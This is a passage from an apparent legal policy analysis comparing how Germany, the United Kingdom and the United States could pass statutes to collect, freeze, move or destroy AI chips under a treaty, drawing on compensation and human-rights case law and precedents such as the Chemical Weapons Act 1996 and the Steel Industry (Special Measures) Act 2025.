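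The last row looks odd because the state has a clearer duty to pay for chips it keeps than for chips it shreds. The Federal Constitutional Court would probably require payment for shredded chips too. Germany could cite the killing of dogs suspected of having rabies, which Lege gives as a standard example of destruction without expropriation, but the comparison is weak. A dog with rabies is dangerous whoever owns it, whereas a laboratory's 24 H100s are harmless while used to design medicines, and the laboratory did nothing to cause the danger.

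Under the rule from the gravel case, owners may not accept an order and then claim compensation, which gives them an awkward incentive to challenge the order itself. The 2016 judgment applies the same rule to regulation that burdens an owner disproportionately.

Under Germany's code of administrative procedure, an objection or lawsuit automatically suspends most official orders until the case is decided. Parliament can remove this automatic suspension by statute, though an owner can then ask a judge to restore it. If a chip law did not include such an exception, any owner could halt the transfer of their chips by filing a short written objection.

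The statute should provide that a legal challenge does not automatically suspend the duties to declare chips, keep them in place and move them, but does still suspend their destruction. It should also require officials to decide on payment in the same document that orders the move. In cases of expropriation, the owner could then dispute the amount in the civil courts while the chips were being moved.

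Some German planning and conservation statutes let owners demand that the state buy their land if a restriction makes it unreasonable for them to keep it. A similar right would be worth copying for AI chips. A hospital whose confidential data made remote computing impractical could then require the government to buy its chips, and officials would not have to guess in advance which owners needed that option.

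### The United Kingdom: Acts that courts cannot strike down

The United Kingdom has no constitutional document that ranks above an Act of Parliament. Under the principle of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, and judges must apply the Acts it passes. They can interpret an Act narrowly and cancel a minister's decision that goes beyond it, but they cannot declare the Act itself invalid.

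Parliament used this power against the Burmah Oil Company in 1965. British forces had destroyed the company's installations near Rangoon in March 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. The company sued for compensation, and in April 1964 the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided by three votes to two that the Crown had to pay for property it had deliberately destroyed in this way. Fourteen months later, the War Damage Act 1965 abolished the right to such compensation, including for past acts, and ordered the courts to dismiss pending claims, so Burmah Oil received nothing from the judgment.

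In principle, a British chip statute could order owners to surrender their hardware without compensation, but Parliament would have to state this clearly. Since at least the First World War, British judges have held that Parliament does not intend to take property without paying for it unless it plainly says so. If the statute did not mention compensation, there would be disputes about what Parliament had intended.

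As a further check, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to read statutes, as far as possible, in line with the European Convention on Human Rights. If that is impossible, the higher courts can issue a declaration of incompatibility, a formal statement that the statute violates the Convention. The statute remains in force, and Parliament or the government then decides whether to change it.

A declaration of incompatibility has little effect in the short run. In December 2004 the House of Lords declared that a law allowing the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with the Convention. The law stayed in force until Parliament replaced it the following March, and most of the men remained locked up until then. A declaration against a law on AI chips would likewise not release servers held under it.

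Regulations are more vulnerable to legal challenge than Acts, because British courts can cancel a minister's regulations for exceeding the powers Parliament gave or, usually, for violating the Convention. The Act itself should therefore set out the duties to declare, freeze and move chips, leaving only technical details to ministers.

### The Convention's property right

The property right in the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights binds both Germany and the United Kingdom. It protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, sets conditions for depriving people of them, and lets governments act in the general interest to control how people use property.

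The European Court of Human Rights explained how these parts relate to each other in *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). Stockholm held permits to expropriate two properties, one for 23 years and the other for eight, but never used them. Bans on building on the land lasted even longer. The owners kept their title, but selling became much harder. By ten votes to nine, the court found a violation because Sweden had not struck a "fair balance" between the public interest and that of the owners, who could neither get the permits shortened nor claim compensation.

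An owner whose chips were frozen for years could make the same argument. The 180-day limit suggested earlier for a US standstill order would also be a good answer in Europe.

Two British cases from 1986 concern how much compensation owners must receive for their property. In *James v. United Kingdom*, the trustees of the Duke of Westminster objected to a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses, many of them in the expensive London district of Belgravia. The court held unanimously that the state can transfer property from one private person to another in the public interest. Owners must normally receive an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but not always the full market price.

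*Lithgow v. United Kingdom* arose when the government nationalised shipbuilding and aircraft companies in 1977. The government based compensation on what the companies' shares would have been worth during the six months ending in February 1974, although inflation had been high since then. The former owners called the payments grossly inadequate. The Strasbourg court accepted the formula and gave governments particular freedom over nationalisation because it involves a whole industry and large public costs.

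*Lithgow* supports a standard price schedule for chips, but copying its three-year gap between valuation and takeover would be a mistake. Shipbuilders lost money under the old valuation date because prices had since risen. Chips usually lose value, so an old date would make the government pay more than they are worth when it takes them.

Britain's handgun ban is an even closer parallel. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, Parliament banned nearly all private handguns. Owners surrendered about 162,000 of them for payment. The government paid Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, a firearms distributor, for its stock but not for its lost business. In *Ian Edgar v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the company's complaint without a full hearing. It held that expected future income is not a possession under the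 Convention and that the ban was within the government's discretion to protect the public.

A cloud company that claimed years of lost rental income would probably get the same answer. Its claim for the chips would be much stronger, since the handgun dealer was paid for its guns.

Parliament could still refuse to pay compensation, as it did in 1965, but the UK would now probably lose at the European Court of Human Rights. In 1995 the court ruled against Belgium for cancelling shipowners' existing compensation claims with a retroactive law. Such a case would take years and usually end in an award of money, because the court rarely orders governments to suspend measures that affect only property.

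### The Chemical Weapons Act 1996

The United Kingdom carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention through the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. Parliament passed it more than a year before the treaty took effect, whereas the US Congress passed its implementing law 540 days after the treaty took effect. The British Act is still in use, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero presented its annual report on it to Parliament in July 2026.

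As a model for collecting chips it is better than the American 1998 Act, because it lets the government remove and destroy objects without convicting anyone. The process has four steps:

- The minister can serve a notice describing a suspicious object, giving the reasons for suspicion and inviting anyone to argue that it is not a chemical weapon. The person holding the object must keep it until a stated date.
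- Officials can enter with the occupier's consent, or with a warrant from a justice of the peace, who needs only reasonable cause to believe that a chemical weapon is there.
- They can take the object away or, if moving it is impractical, immobilise it and attach a warning.
- The minister can order its destruction, but only in the second six months after the removal or warning.

The notice works as a small standstill order. The last step suits a chip treaty well because officials can take control of the hardware at once, which satisfies the 120-day deadline, while the owner has six months to object before they do anything irreversible.

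The Act also covers equipment and buildings for making chemical weapons. The minister can order their owner to destroy or alter them, and officials can do the work if the owner does not comply. A separate section covers property when there is nobody to serve with a notice. Chip inspectors would need a similar provision for servers that nobody admitted owning.

The compensation clauses are much less suitable. The *Compensation for destruction or alteration* section and its counterpart for weapons mainly help people whose object or building was destroyed and who never received the required notice. An owner who did receive notice generally gets nothing. That is fair for nerve gas, which nobody may lawfully keep. A British chip statute that copied these clauses would pay owners only when officials had made a mistake with the paperwork, and would probably breach the Convention.

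The British Act differs most from American law on inspections. The minister can authorise OPCW inspectors to enter a site without a judge's warrant, and nobody can challenge that authorisation in court until the inspection is over. Parliament made owners wait for a hearing so that a lawsuit could not use up the treaty's time limit.

A permanent ban on court challenges would be a mistake. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court, by four votes to three, refused to read a law as barring all review of a tribunal that handles complaints about the intelligence services. Judges would have far less reason to avoid applying a clause that only delays review for a few days.

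### A statute in one day

Parliament can act quickly when the government controls the House of Commons. In April 2025 ministers feared that Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, would let the last two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go out. A blast furnace that cools completely may never restart. Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 passed both houses and became law that day.

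The Act lets a minister order a steel company to keep its equipment running. If the company disobeys, officials can enter by force, take control of the equipment and run it themselves. Managers who disobey without a reasonable excuse face up to two years in prison. Jingye kept legal ownership, and the Act left compensation to later regulations.

This combination of government control and private title is close to what Article V requires. But the steel Act was easier to write because it concerned one industry and, in practice, one site. Its drafters didn't have to define a covered cluster or decide how to treat 48 gamers in an apartment block. Parliament could pass a chip bill in a day only if officials had spent months drafting it, and members would have almost no chance to correct mistakes.

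Britain, unlike Germany, can lawfully pass the statute first and set compensation later. But owners who do not know what they will be paid have a reason to hide their chips, so a British statute should include the price schedule from the start.

### Where each country would lose time

| Stage | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the statute | Congress and the president must usually agree | 142 days from the Fukushima disaster to the nuclear Act | One day at the fastest |
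| Writing the rules | Notice and comment, unless an exception applies | Rules must fit limits set in the statute | No general duty to take comments, but courts can cancel the rules |
| Ordering one owner to move chips | The order stands unless a judge blocks it | A lawsuit suspends it unless the statute says otherwise | The order stands unless a judge blocks it |
| Challenging the statute | Courts can block or strike it down | Only the Federal Constitutional Court can void it | No court can void it |

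Germany's greatest risk is poor drafting, because omitting a clause on payment or suspension could delay the whole programme. If the statute is drafted correctly, German courts seem less likely to block it than American courts, because only one German court can void it. The 2016 judgment also rejected the companies' complaint that parliament had acted too hastily, because the Basic Law does not separately require parliament to investigate facts or give reasons before legislating.

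In the United Kingdom, delays would come mostly from court challenges to officials' decisions. If a minister misread the Act or treated an owner unfairly, a judge could cancel the minister's order, though usually not the whole programme. Owners generally have three months to bring such a case, which is most of the treaty's 120 days, so a chip statute should set a shorter limit.

Parliament can pass a statute in a day and repeal it just as fast, so politics could undo the British advantage. Other treaty members might trust an American statute more than a British one once the Supreme Court had upheld it.

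Differences in compensation could also lead companies to move chips between countries before the treaty begins. If Germany offered the full market price, Britain two-thirds of it and the United States nothing until a lawsuit ended, a company with spare servers would have a strong incentive to ship them to Frankfurt during the negotiations. Governments could remove that incentive by agreeing on a common price schedule in the treaty and writing it into each national statute. American courts could still award more, but owners in every country would start from the same offer.
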